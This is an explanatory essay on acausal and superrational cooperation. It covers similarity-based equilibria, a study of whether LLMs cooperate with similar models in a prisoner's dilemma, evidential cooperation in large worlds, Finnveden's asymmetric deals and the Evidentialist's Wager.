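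Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other $3. Each player chooses a policy, which is a threshold, and the policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus noise that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so the number never exceeds 1 and both always cooperate.

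Nora would lose by lowering her threshold to 0.9, because this would make her policy less like the other one as well as less cooperative. The gap between the two policies would be 0.1. She would cooperate if the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time, so she would save 20 cents on average. But the other policy would cooperate only if the noise is at most 0.9, so it would defect 10% of the time, which would cost her 30 cents on average. Overall, she would be 10 cents worse off.

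Both players choosing a threshold of 1 is therefore an equilibrium, but there are others. Both can choose 0.5 and cooperate half the time, and neither gains by changing her threshold alone. Both can also choose zero or below and never cooperate.

Their main theorem is that, in any two-player game, some measure of difference makes an outcome an equilibrium if and only if the outcome gives each player at least her minimax payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the other player does. Full access to source code makes the same range of outcomes possible, so in principle players can achieve as much with a single number measuring their difference as with each other's whole program. This holds even if the number can only be 0 or 1.

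The measure of "difference" used in the proof needn't reflect how different two policies are in any ordinary sense. To support a given outcome, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues pick one policy for each player and use a measure that returns 0 if the players submit exactly those two policies and 1 otherwise. Each chosen policy punishes the other player as harshly as possible if the measure returns 1. If cooperating costs $1 and gives the other player $2, such a measure can support an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time.

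A second theorem rules out this lopsidedness if the measure behaves more like a measure of similarity. The measure must be symmetric between the players, no policy can count as closer to a given policy than an exact copy does, and high values must give little information about the other policy. Under these conditions, in symmetric games with additive payoffs, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. If one player got less, she could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

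To test whether agents would find these equilibria, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a harder version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each action is a mathematical function. A network cooperates to the extent that its function is close to one target function and defects to the extent that it is close to another. Each network scores −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The networks took turns training, each to score as high as possible against the other's current policy.

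The networks did badly when they started from random settings. In each of 26 runs at least one network scored below −5, and the average score was about −5.26. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies does better than defecting only against an opponent that already has such a policy, so neither network would have scored higher by changing first.

The researchers then added a pretraining stage in which each network learned, on its own, to do well against an exact copy of itself and against networks with random settings. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as the difference grew. When the networks then trained against each other in pairs, 26 of 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average score over all 28 pairs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and partners' scores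 typically differed by only 0.04.

Much of the cooperation came from the pretraining. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of it, then unlearned some of that cooperation while training against each other. The experiment shows that such equilibria can hold once agents are near them, but not that agents who start without any inclination to cooperate with their own kind will acquire one.

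In this game, as in program games, the principals don't need acausal reasoning, because Nora's choice of threshold affects the number that the other policy receives. This no longer holds if someone announces a similarity score before Nora acts, because her action can't change the score or the other player's response to it.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, put nine large language models in that position. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout, often arguing, as a causal theorist would, that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Models that calculated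 an expected payoff usually treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would act as they did, and assumed that otherwise it would defect.

That is sensible if the score measures such a probability. Kundu and colleagues tested whether the score's source affected the models' decisions by telling them where it came from. Some of the stated sources were relevant, such as answers to Newcomb-like problems, and others were random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to relevant ones. Agents that believe a similarity score can therefore cooperate even when their decisions are unconnected, and one of them can exploit the other's mistake.

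Even a correctly calculated similarity score can measure the wrong thing. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from how often two models gave the same answers, scores based on moral questions led to mostly cooperative play, while scores based on a very difficult academic exam were so low that the models nearly always defected. The pairs of models and the game were the same in both cases, so at most one of these scores can have been a good guide to whether the models would make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

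### Correlation as a matter of belief

Two reasoners in different universes have no shared code to inspect and no mediator to give them a score, so any correlation between them has to come from what each believes about the other. One objection to acausal cooperation is that this makes the correlation troublingly subjective.

Even if Nora had a complete description of how Tomas, a distant reasoner, makes decisions, she couldn't work out what he will choose, because his mind is as complicated as hers. But if she noticed that parts of his reasoning resemble parts of hers, she would become more confident that they will choose alike. Nothing passes between them, and the output of his decision procedure is already a mathematical fact. The correlation consists of the high probability she gives to their choices matching.

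Every probability is somebody's estimate, so this alone would be a weak complaint, but most estimates are eventually tested. A forecaster who keeps giving a 90% chance of rain on dry days finds out that she is wrong. Nora needs to estimate both the probability *x* that Tomas cooperates if she does and the probability *y* that he cooperates if she doesn't. She will make only one of those choices, so she can never check the estimate for the other against a result.

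Suppose the agents in a population play the dollar game many times against different partners, always defect, and learn afterwards what their partners did. They all find that *y* is close to zero. Cooperating is then worthwhile for anyone who thinks *x* is at least 1/3. An agent who thinks *x* is 0.3 keeps defecting, and her record gives her no evidence about *x*. Agents in separate universes can't test *y* either, because they never learn what their partners did.

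Two reasoners might therefore agree on every settled question and still disagree about what would follow from an act that neither performs. Suppose Nora considers committing to help anyone who makes the same commitment. From how she reasons about minds like Tomas's, she expects him to respond badly, so she doesn't commit. Tomas, who reasons differently, expected her to commit and would have done the same. Both lose the benefit, and because Nora never commits, neither is shown to be wrong about what would have happened if she had.

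One reply is that Nora can learn from other people's choices. If she has records of a thousand pairs of sisters who played the dollar game, she can estimate *x* and *y* from them, and anyone else with the same records will get the same figures. This reply works well for nearby agents but less well for more distant ones, because nobody has records of pairs in different universes. Nora would have to assume that she and Tomas are like the pairs she has observed, and two people with the same records can disagree about that.

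Cooperating at random now and then would test *x* only if the partner can observe or predict what she does and respond to it. She wants to know what partners do when an argument has persuaded her to cooperate. If she rolls a die instead, she learns only what they do when her choice is random, and there is no reason to expect their reasoning to correlate with a die roll.

Löb's theorem doesn't remove the difficulty either. Two FairBots cooperate without estimating *x* or *y*, but Nora first has to decide to let a FairBot choose for her. Whether that is wise depends on what Tomas would do if she did, which requires another estimate of the same kind. They also can't avoid estimates by simulating each other completely, because they can't both wait for the other's answer. If Nora did learn what Tomas had chosen, her own choice would no longer be evidence about it.

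A more ambitious reply is to try to derive the correlation from good reasoning itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), agents predict their own future actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent inside it, whereas ordinary models of learning treat an agent's behaviour as separate from the world it learns about. The agent's own actions can therefore be evidence about other agents. Two agents might be similar because they have a common origin, such as shared genes or the same underlying AI model, or because they independently arrived at similar solutions to similar problems.

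Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling in an agent's beliefs by comparing the joint probability of a policy and an environment to the product of their separate probabilities. For example, if Nora thinks that she and Tomas are each 50% likely to cooperate, and she treats their choices as independent, she would give a 25% probability to both cooperating. If she gives it 40% instead, her beliefs are coupled.

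They then consider an ideal reasoner that gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, a mathematical form of Occam's razor. A universe full of agents built to one design has a shorter description than one in which every agent is different. They prove that such a reasoner's beliefs always contain some coupling between its own policy and its environment. So a belief in correlation needn't be an arbitrary assumption, because it follows from a preference for simple hypotheses that many people accept for other reasons.

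The amount of coupling depends on the agent's prior, so the proof doesn't make it objective. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a prior could couple agents who have no functional similarity. They also describe cases in which strongly coupled beliefs about universes lead to exactly the same predictions as uncoupled ones. The length of a description also depends on the language used to write it, so two reasoners who both favour simplicity can start from different priors.

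Their results on how such agents end up behaving leave the same gap. If each agent's hypotheses include the truth, agents in repeated games approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Its beliefs about acts it never tries may still differ from everyone else's. A stronger kind of equilibrium requires all the agents to use the same method for working out what would happen if one of them behaved differently. Other writers call this kind "objective", but Meulemans and colleagues prefer "common knowledge" because any such method rests on assumptions. These agents also learn by watching one another play, which agents in separate universes can't do.

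Capable reasoners might still converge if a small set of methods is by far the best for predicting how complicated procedures behave, and every sufficiently good reasoner discovers it. Nora and Tomas would then think about untried acts in the same way, even without evidence that required it. This is plausible for near-copies, where almost any sensible method gives the same answer, but much less certain for very different minds. Reasoners might keep finding better methods indefinitely, each with its own implications for acts that nobody performs, and the number of questions about such acts may grow faster than the evidence that could constrain the answers. Treutlein assumes a common prior in his model of cooperation between universes, and lists relaxing that assumption as an important area for future work.

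## Extending the reasoning to other universes

Nora and Tomas live in different universes, so neither can pay the other a dollar. Oesterheld argued in 2017 that they can still face something like a prisoner's dilemma if each cares about what happens in the other's universe.

Suppose Nora cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a universe with little suffering left. She can use her remaining resources to reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or to build a society whose members live happily, make art and do science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. Tomas, one of these agents, cares about art and about the world being interesting, and his universe already has plenty of both. It also has wars, loneliness and animals in pain, and he could reduce this suffering with little loss of what he values. If he and Nora reason alike, her choice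 to build the society is evidence that he reduces the suffering, and that reduction is worth far more to her than the unit she gives up.

Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality. Most writers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), although Nguyen and Aldred (2024) point out in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that EDT is not the only theory that supports it. Any acausal decision theory supports it if the theory treats Nora's decision and Tomas's as linked.

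### The premises

The argument rests on five premises. Together they imply that each agent should act at home on a compromise between everyone's values.

| Premise | Without it |
|---|---|
| The world holds many agents who decide much as Nora does. | Her choice is evidence about nobody else's. |
| Some of them have different values from hers. | They already pursue what she wants, so she has nothing to trade. |
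| Agents care about what happens in places where they cannot act. | Nothing Nora does at home benefits Tomas, and nothing he does benefits her. |
| Each can serve the others' values at home at modest cost. | Helping costs as much as it brings in. |
| Some acausal decision theory is correct. | The evidence gives her no reason to act. |

In Hofstadter's game, a game master hands out the money. ECL needs no game master, because the payoff is the state of the other universe. Someone who wants a distant forest to survive gets what she wants if it survives, even if she never hears of it again. Similarly, Nora wants less suffering in Tomas's universe, so she gets what she wants if there is less, and nothing has to travel from his universe to hers.

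This works only for agents who care about states of the world. An agent who cares only about her own experiences, or only about keeping certain rules herself, gains nothing from what Tomas does. Oesterheld thinks few people care only about these things. In a survey of philosophers he cites, only 23.6% described their values as consequentialist, which roughly means judging acts by their outcomes, but 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five.

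Distance is a more common obstacle. Most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give little to save children abroad. If Nora cares a thousandth as much about suffering in other universes as about suffering at home, Tomas has to relieve a thousand times as much of it to make up for what she gives up.

The premise about different values also needs a defence, because agents who reason correctly about decisions might all end up with the same values. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory covers only how an agent should pursue her aims. Twenty sadists playing for hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate as twenty people playing for money. He also observes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik both take non-causal considerations seriously but have very different values. He accepts that values and ways of deciding may be correlated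 to some extent, but doubts that the correlation is strong enough to make ECL unimportant.

Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel. If steel makes either product equally well, each would give up as much of their own product as they gained from the other's help, so they have no reason to cooperate. They can gain if production differs between the universes, for example if staples are easier to make where the queen lives. Nora can't help some agents at all, such as a species that cares only about its own members and can't exist under the physical laws of her universe.

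If Nora sought a better bargain, in which everyone helps her and she helps nobody, whatever led her to that policy would also lead the others to their own versions of it. For example, if a player named Dennis settles on "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", he has evidence that a player named Dana has settled on "cooperate, unless your name is Dana".

Oesterheld gives a simplified calculation of how far the compromise goes. Suppose *n* agents make perfectly correlated decisions. Each can add either *u* units to her own values or *v* units to the values of each of *k* agents picked at random from the group. If Nora, one of these agents, serves her own values, everyone else does the same, and she gets *u*. If she helps others, so does everyone, and each of the *n* agents has a *k*/*n* chance of picking her. Her expected gain is then *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *v* = *kv*, so she should help others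 if *kv* is greater than *u*. When *k* is 1, she should help a stranger whenever she can do even slightly more for his values than for her own.

Nora's own values therefore get no priority, at least when everyone faces the same choice. Oesterheld concludes that even when cooperators face different choices, they should all maximize the same weighted sum of their values, although choosing the weights is a separate bargaining problem. If their utilities are additively separable, meaning that each universe contributes to the total independently of the others, each agent can maximize this sum in its own universe without knowing what the others are doing. Someone who wants a theorem proved at least once, anywhere, doesn't fit this assumption, because a second proof adds nothing.

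A causal theorist rejects the step from evidence to action. She would still commit today to cooperating with her copies if she learned that someone would copy her tomorrow, because her commitment would affect them all. But Tomas already exists and nobody copied him from Nora, so no commitment Nora makes can affect him.

Nora has reason to look for partners in other universes, despite the billions of people on Earth, because she knows too much about people here for her own choices to be much evidence of theirs. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the postcards in one of Hofstadter's games and tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs. Nora will never get such news from another universe, so her own decision remains some of the best evidence she has about what agents there decide.

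### A large world, and perhaps an infinite one

Nobody has found life beyond Earth, but the region astronomers can observe is probably a small part of what exists. Light from farther away has not had time to arrive, and because space is expanding, some regions can never exchange signals.

Oesterheld doesn't rely on any one physical theory. The least exotic possibility is that space is infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model at the time. Eternal inflation, another popular theory, implies many universes with different physical constants. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality keeps branching. Tentative polls found that between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted this interpretation. Branching would give even causal decision theorists a limited reason to cooperate, because a commitment made now affects all of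 an agent's later branches.

Nora doesn't have to be sure that any of these theories is true. Even if she thinks there is only a 50% chance that other civilizations exist, her decision matters far more if they do, so Oesterheld suggests that she give that case more weight. He notes that for someone who cares about average welfare, the argument can instead favor giving more weight to a small world, because a single agent may affect the average much more there.

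Several of these theories imply infinitely many agents, which makes it a problem to compare actions by their total utility. If infinitely many universes each contribute at least one unit of value, the total is infinite whether or not Nora helps Tomas. If infinitely many others each subtract a unit, the total is undefined. Correlation doesn't solve this by itself, because adding 100 units in each of infinitely many universes still leaves an infinite total infinite. The problem is worse if every possible world exists, as modal realists believe. Everything that can happen then happens somewhere whatever Nora does, and Oesterheld concedes that no action seems better than another.

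One reply is to compare averages over larger and larger regions of space. A single kind act makes no difference to the average over an infinite universe. But if one agent in a million decides as Nora does, and each of them adds 100 units, the average rises by 0.0001 units per agent, however large the region. An acausal theorist can therefore think her decision matters in an infinite world, even where a causal theorist with the same values can't.

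The drawback of averaging is that the result depends on the order of counting. Two people can count the same infinite collection of universes without skipping any, yet one can count one good universe for every bad one while the other counts two good ones for every bad one. Within a single space, counting outward in a growing sphere gives a natural order, but universes with no spatial relation to each other have no such order.

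Another reply is to give the universes weights that add up to 1, for instance by giving more weight to those with simpler descriptions. The weighted total is finite as long as there is a limit to how good or bad any universe can be. But Nora then has to accept that a person's welfare counts for less in a complicated universe, and Tomas may use different weights. Causal theorists who care about total welfare face the same problem, so it is not an objection to ECL in particular, but there is no agreed solution. Oesterheld writes that he is unsure how to deal with infinities in ethics.

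### Helping agents who cannot help back

Nora needs evidence that somebody serves her values, but it doesn't have to be Tomas. Her decision can provide that evidence even if the agents who help her aren't the ones she helps.

Oesterheld illustrates this with six players in a circle, each of whom can give the next player $5 or keep $2 for herself. Nora, one of the players, can receive money only from the player before her, whom she cannot help in return. If all their decisions are perfectly correlated, she gets $5 by cooperating and $2 by defecting, just as she would with a single partner.

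If the six played many rounds, causal theorists could cooperate too, by copying what the player before them did last. But Nora's influence would have to pass around the circle to reach the player before her, the only one who can reward her, and any player who broke the pattern would stop it. The correlation between Nora and that player doesn't depend on anyone in between.

Suppose instead that the players stand in a long line. Each can still give the next player $5 or keep $2, but the first player can't receive anything and the last has nobody to give to. Players can't reward those before them, however often they play, so causal cooperation is impossible. Acausal cooperation still works if the players don't know their positions, because Nora probably has someone before her. Even in a line of two, she has a 50% chance of being second, so with perfect correlation she gets $2.50 on average by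 cooperating and $2 by defecting.

If the players learn their positions, however, they all keep their $2. The first player knows that nobody can help her, so she keeps hers. The second expects this and keeps his. The third expects the second to keep his, and so on down the line, so the forty-second player keeps his only because he has thought about the forty-one before him.

An updateless agent avoids this by choosing a policy as if she didn't yet know her position. If she turns out to be first, she gives up $2 and gets nothing, much as a UDT agent pays the $100 after an unlucky coin toss. Oesterheld recommends being updateless for this reason. An ordinary EDT agent at the front of the line has no reason to cooperate, and the others can keep cooperating only if they avoid thinking about her.

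The line can also branch, as in another of Oesterheld's games, where each player can either keep $5 or give $2 to each of at least three players farther along. If everyone cooperates and the line is long enough, players receive more on average than the $5 they could have kept, because each cooperator gives away at least $6 in total.

This pattern resembles a hierarchy of power. Suppose an advanced civilization finds a primitive one that can neither help nor threaten it, and the leader's advisers recommend destroying the primitive civilization and taking its resources. If she doesn't know whether hers is the most powerful civilization, she has a reason to refuse, because her decision is evidence about how stronger civilizations will treat hers. Once she learns that hers is the most powerful, she keeps that reason only if she reasons updatelessly.

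Knowledge can be unequal in the same way. The inhabitants of a universe with very simple laws may see no reason to believe in other universes, so they cooperate only among themselves. Oesterheld thinks that agents in more complicated universes should still help them. Those agents may themselves have values that better-informed agents, unknown to them, know about and could serve.

Nora can safely exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Every superrational cooperator knows that this rule won't exclude them, so Nora loses nothing if others adopt it too. Any stricter rule is risky. For example, if she refuses to help agents who can't repay her, she has evidence that agents she can't repay refuse to help her.

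Oesterheld complicates this by noting that correlation is a matter of degree. For two agents who can help each other, he derives the same cost-benefit rule that applied to Nora and her sister, so a stronger correlation justifies more help. This suggests that, in such pairs, Nora should favour the agents most like her. In the circle, however, her choice depends on her correlation with the player who can help her, not the one she helps. Oesterheld leaves open whether his result for pairs holds in larger patterns, and whether superrational agents would form clusters with those most correlated with them.

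Nora gains nothing by pretending to cooperate, because agents in other universes can't observe her. In ordinary dealings, a person may benefit from looking generous and gets no reward for help that nobody notices. In ECL, a half-hearted effort is evidence of half-hearted efforts elsewhere, and time spent wondering how others might cheat is evidence that they are wasting their time too.

### Agents with unequal options

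The players in these games all have the same two options, so two of them do the same thing when they pick the same option. If Tomas's resources and opportunities are nothing like Nora's, it is much less clear what he would have to do to match her. Finnveden (2023) proposes in *Asymmetric ECL* that the agents match at a more abstract level, in the procedure they use to decide.

An agent following this procedure looks for a joint policy, which assigns an act to every agent. She must expect to do better by following the policy than by pursuing only her own values, taking into account how much her following it raises the probability that the others do too. The same must hold for every other agent. The policy should also leave no mutual gains unused, divide the gains fairly and be easy for everyone to settle on. The procedure doesn't mention any particular agent's circumstances, so Nora's decision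 to follow it has a clear counterpart in Tomas's universe, even if it recommends quite different acts there.

Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks following a shared policy makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the policy has Alice pay her $1 and Bob transfer *t* dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5*t* − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *t*. Both gain if *t* is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests they might settle on $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents.

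The example leads to a general condition. Call the rise in probability that each agent expects her influence, bearing in mind that nothing causal is involved. Call the benefit she can give the other, divided by what it costs her, her leverage. If at least one of them can adjust how much to give, a deal that benefits both exists exactly when

Alice's influence × Bob's influence × Alice's leverage × Bob's leverage > 1.

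A larger transfer makes the deal better for Alice and worse for Bob in the same proportion, so its size cancels out when Finnveden multiplies their two conditions. In this example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. The product includes each agent's gains only as a ratio to that agent's own losses, so we can tell whether a deal exists without comparing one agent's utility with another's.

In another of his examples, Alice wants paperclips and lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples and lives where both cost $6. Alice's leverage is 6, because she can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, and Bob's is 1. If each has an influence of 0.1, the product of their leverages and influences is 0.06, which is too low for them to make a deal.

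Finnveden then supposes that the universe contains huge numbers of agents in Alice's position and huge numbers in Bob's. Alice's own output now hardly matters. If she joins the deal, other paperclip-lovers become more likely to join too, and most of what she loses is the paperclips they stop making. Suppose she has an influence of 0.2 on each of them and 0.1 on each staple-lover, while Bob has an influence of 0.2 on each staple-lover and 0.1 on each paperclip-lover. Only the ratio of these two influences matters, so the condition becomes (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 × 1 > 1. The left side is 1.5, so a deal is possible.

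If both sides have the same number of agents, the deal benefits both when each staple-lover makes between two and three paperclips for every one that each paperclip-lover gives up. If there are twice as many paperclip-lovers, the range becomes four to six. The number of agents on each side affects the terms of the deal but not whether one exists. In an infinite world, the agents would therefore need to know only how common each kind is relative to the other.

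Paperclip-lovers and staple-lovers may disagree about which group is larger, because each agent can take her own existence as evidence that agents like her are common. If each side thinks it outnumbers the other two to one, the paperclip-lovers will want at least four paperclips from each staple-lover, and the staple-lovers will offer at most one and a half. Less often, disagreement can make a deal easier, as when each side thinks it is the rarer one.

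Finnveden expects agents to have more influence on those who resemble them, which makes deals harder to reach. For example, if influence is 0.2 within each side but only 0.01 between them, a deal requires the product of the two leverages to exceed 400. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more strongly with those who share their values.

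In *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence* (2023), Finnveden extends the condition to agents who can gather evidence about how strongly they correlate, which can lead them to abandon a deal. Suppose the paperclip-lovers can find out whether their influence on the staple-lovers is 0.15 or 0.05, and think each equally likely. If it is 0.05 and nothing else changes, the left side of the condition falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and they no longer want to take part. They might therefore prefer to commit before looking.

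Finnveden acknowledges gaps in the procedure. The calculation assumes that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs, but in practice they would be guessing. A person's crude attempt to follow the procedure may also be weak evidence about agents who can carry it out properly. And the procedure compares cooperating with everyone to cooperating with nobody, although two agents might do better with a deal that excludes a third.

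### Similarity and mutual modelling

People often discuss ECL together with acausal trade. In acausal trade, two agents model each other, and each cooperates only if she predicts that the other will. The agents can be very different, as FairBots can, but they have to avoid an endless loop of mutual prediction. In ECL, Nora doesn't have to predict Tomas's decision in detail, because her belief that they reason alike links his decision to hers.

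Oesterheld regards superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' knowledge directly implies that their decisions are correlated, so they don't need to model each other explicitly. Superrationality is also much easier to apply. He recommends it to humans, whereas writers on acausal trade usually have superintelligent AI systems in mind.

The line between the two isn't sharp. Oesterheld notes that agents can create a correlation between their decisions by each resolving to do what the other does, even if their minds weren't alike to begin with. And an agent practising ECL needs at least a rough model of the others, because she has to judge who reasons like her and what they value. Many agents fall between Nora's exact copy and an alien whose source code she has read, because they are somewhat like her and she can partly predict them.

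The difference still affects whom she should help. If she can predict Tomas's response in detail, she can make her help depend on it and give nothing to agents who wouldn't reciprocate. If she can rely only on similarity, she can't identify those agents, and a policy of refusing to help anyone who can't repay her may work to her disadvantage.

### What the argument would have people do

Oesterheld's practical advice begins with comparative advantage. If a resource is only mildly useful to Nora but very useful by the standards of other widespread values, she should let it serve those values. In each decision, she should focus mainly on the values with the most at stake.

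Specialization can also favour looking after one's own values. If the queen and the king each get better at making a product the more they make of it, each does best to stick to one product, and both are already motivated to make their own. Nora also knows her own values better than she knows anyone else's. But Oesterheld thinks that humans rarely have a strong advantage at pursuing their own goals, because money, knowledge and political influence are useful for almost any goal.

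He also advises people to do less to spread the values that set them apart. Suppose Nora cares more about suffering than most agents do and campaigns to make her society care more about it, at the expense of its concern for nature or art. Her decision is evidence that agents who care less than average about suffering are campaigning for the opposite change in their own societies. These efforts cancel out, so it would be better if nobody made them. Oesterheld makes an exception for societies whose values are far from the average among superrational cooperators, because everyone has some reason to move those societies towards that average.

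He recommends promoting concerns that many agents probably share, openness to several moral views at once, and careful moral reflection. He also recommends encouraging ordinary cooperation between people who know nothing about ECL. Suppose, for example, that two people face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If both players' values are equally common across universes, a bystander practising ECL adds up their payoffs, which total 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. She should therefore encourage each of them to cooperate, even if she has no interest of her own in the result.

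All this advice assumes that Nora has some idea of what distant agents value. Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, objects that two agents' decisions are linked only under much stricter conditions than most advocates suppose. He argues that we should therefore expect the agents whose decisions are linked to a given human's either to share roughly her values or to have values she can hardly predict. Nora would have nothing to trade with agents of the first kind and wouldn't know what to offer the others.

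Oesterheld had already considered the problem of unknown values, and part of his answer is that Nora doesn't have to identify any particular species. An attempt to help one group that goes slightly wrong will still help a neighbouring group if the values of evolved agents lie close together, but it may help nobody if those values form small clusters far apart. He thinks evolution gives some clues about these values. Extraterrestrials are unlikely to care much about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care about satisfying the preferences of at least some other agents.

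Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out even one could ruin the resulting world. For example, a being that understood everything except boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Oesterheld replies that such a world would still be much better than one full of suffering, though he admits that his own concern with suffering may influence this judgement. He also warns against assuming that distant agents would agree with us if they thought harder. He is tempted to believe that conservationists would come to share his view of wild animals' suffering, but they might equally assume that he would adopt theirs if he spent more time admiring nature.

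His other answer is to act in ways that will be useful whatever distant agents turn out to value. People can study the question, spread the idea of ECL, and try to make sure that their descendants, who may be better at working out those values, cooperate too. Oesterheld also includes making sure that future AI systems reason well about decision theory, which he thinks could be among the most effective things to do.

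These replies don't fully answer Buhler's objection. Evidence about evolved agents in general helps Nora only if the agents whose decisions are linked to hers are typical, and Buhler doubts that she can predict what those particular agents value. Leaving the problem to wiser successors is more promising, but it gives Nora little guidance about which values to serve now. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper and carried out some of the later research, says in its *Overview* that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

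## Weak correlations with very many agents

Even if Nora knew what distant agents value, her decision might be only weak evidence about theirs. Suppose that her cooperating raises the probability that any given stranger cooperates by one in a billion. With only one stranger, she should defect unless she would gain at least a billion times as much from his help as she would lose by helping him. But with a trillion such strangers, her cooperating raises the number she can expect to cooperate by a thousand.

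With one partner, cooperating was worthwhile if the rise in probability multiplied by the benefit at least equalled the cost. If *n* strangers each correlate with Nora to degree *r*, and the benefits they provide add up, the expected benefit is *n* times as large, so cooperating is worthwhile when *nrb* ≥ *c*. A large enough *n* will satisfy this however small *r* is, so in a universe as large as the one Oesterheld describes, the strength of the correlation hardly seems to matter.

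Voting has the same structure on a smaller scale. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* opens with elections and factory-farmed meat, where much good comes about if everyone does their part. A single vote hardly ever changes the result, but an evidential theorist can treat Nora's vote as evidence about whether other people will vote. If a million supporters of her candidate are each 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote if she does, she can expect a thousand extra votes along with her own. But the other candidate's supporters may be deciding whether to vote in much the same way. If a million of them correlate with her equally strongly, she should also expect a thousand extra votes against her candidate, so the net gain is only her own vote. The correlations help her only if they add more votes for her candidate than for the other.

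### The Evidentialist's Wager

The sum might matter even to someone who thinks EDT is probably wrong. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is right should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she finds CDT much more plausible.

Their main case is a medical version of Newcomb's problem. Nora can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a box that certainly holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put ten doses in the opaque box only if she expected Nora to take it alone. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1, so taking one box is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both is better by exactly one life, because her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box.

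Suppose Nora gives EDT a credence of 1% and weighs the two theories by multiplying her credence in each by the number of lives at stake according to it. EDT gets 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and CDT gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she takes both boxes. EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large for the two theories to tie.

Weak correlations with other people can make up the difference. Suppose some strangers face the same kind of choice, and each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if Nora does. Each stranger adds 0.01 × 8.8 lives to the stakes for EDT but nothing for CDT, because Nora's choice doesn't causally affect theirs. With 1,025 strangers, the two theories are exactly balanced, and with any more she should take one box.

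MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative. The strangers don't have to live in other universes, because they could be future people. MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimates that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, and that the future could contain 10³⁴ years of life if people spread beyond Earth, or 10⁵⁴ if life becomes mostly digital. The argument also works for someone torn between CDT and FDT, since FDT is sensitive to the same kind of dependence between decisions. But it does require altruism, because someone who wanted the medicine only for her own family would gain nothing from what strangers do with their boxes.

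### Whether to hedge

The wager assumes that Nora should hedge, meaning that she should give weight to a theory she thinks is probably false if enough is at stake according to it. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two cases. In the first, a predictor offers a visible box holding a stick of gum and an opaque box, which holds a million doses of the cure only if the predictor expected Nora to leave the gum. It seems clear that Nora should leave it. In the second, the visible box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either nothing or both a million doses and the gum. It seems clear that she should now take both boxes. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box in each case and CDT recommends taking both, so neither theory alone fits both intuitions, but hedging does.

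They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5 to read. If Nora should do whatever the correct theory recommends, she shouldn't buy it, because taking one box without paying for the book is better under EDT than paying first, and taking both boxes without paying is better under CDT. Yet refusing to spend $5 seems reckless when up to ten lives are at stake.

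Hedging requires a rule for combining the theories, and Nora may be unsure about that rule too. On a view called My Favourite Theory, she should just follow the theory she finds most credible. If she can't decide between that view and hedging, she needs a further rule for weighing them, then another for weighing rules of that kind, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and leave it unsolved, so they conclude only that if Nora ought to hedge, she should generally do as EDT recommends.

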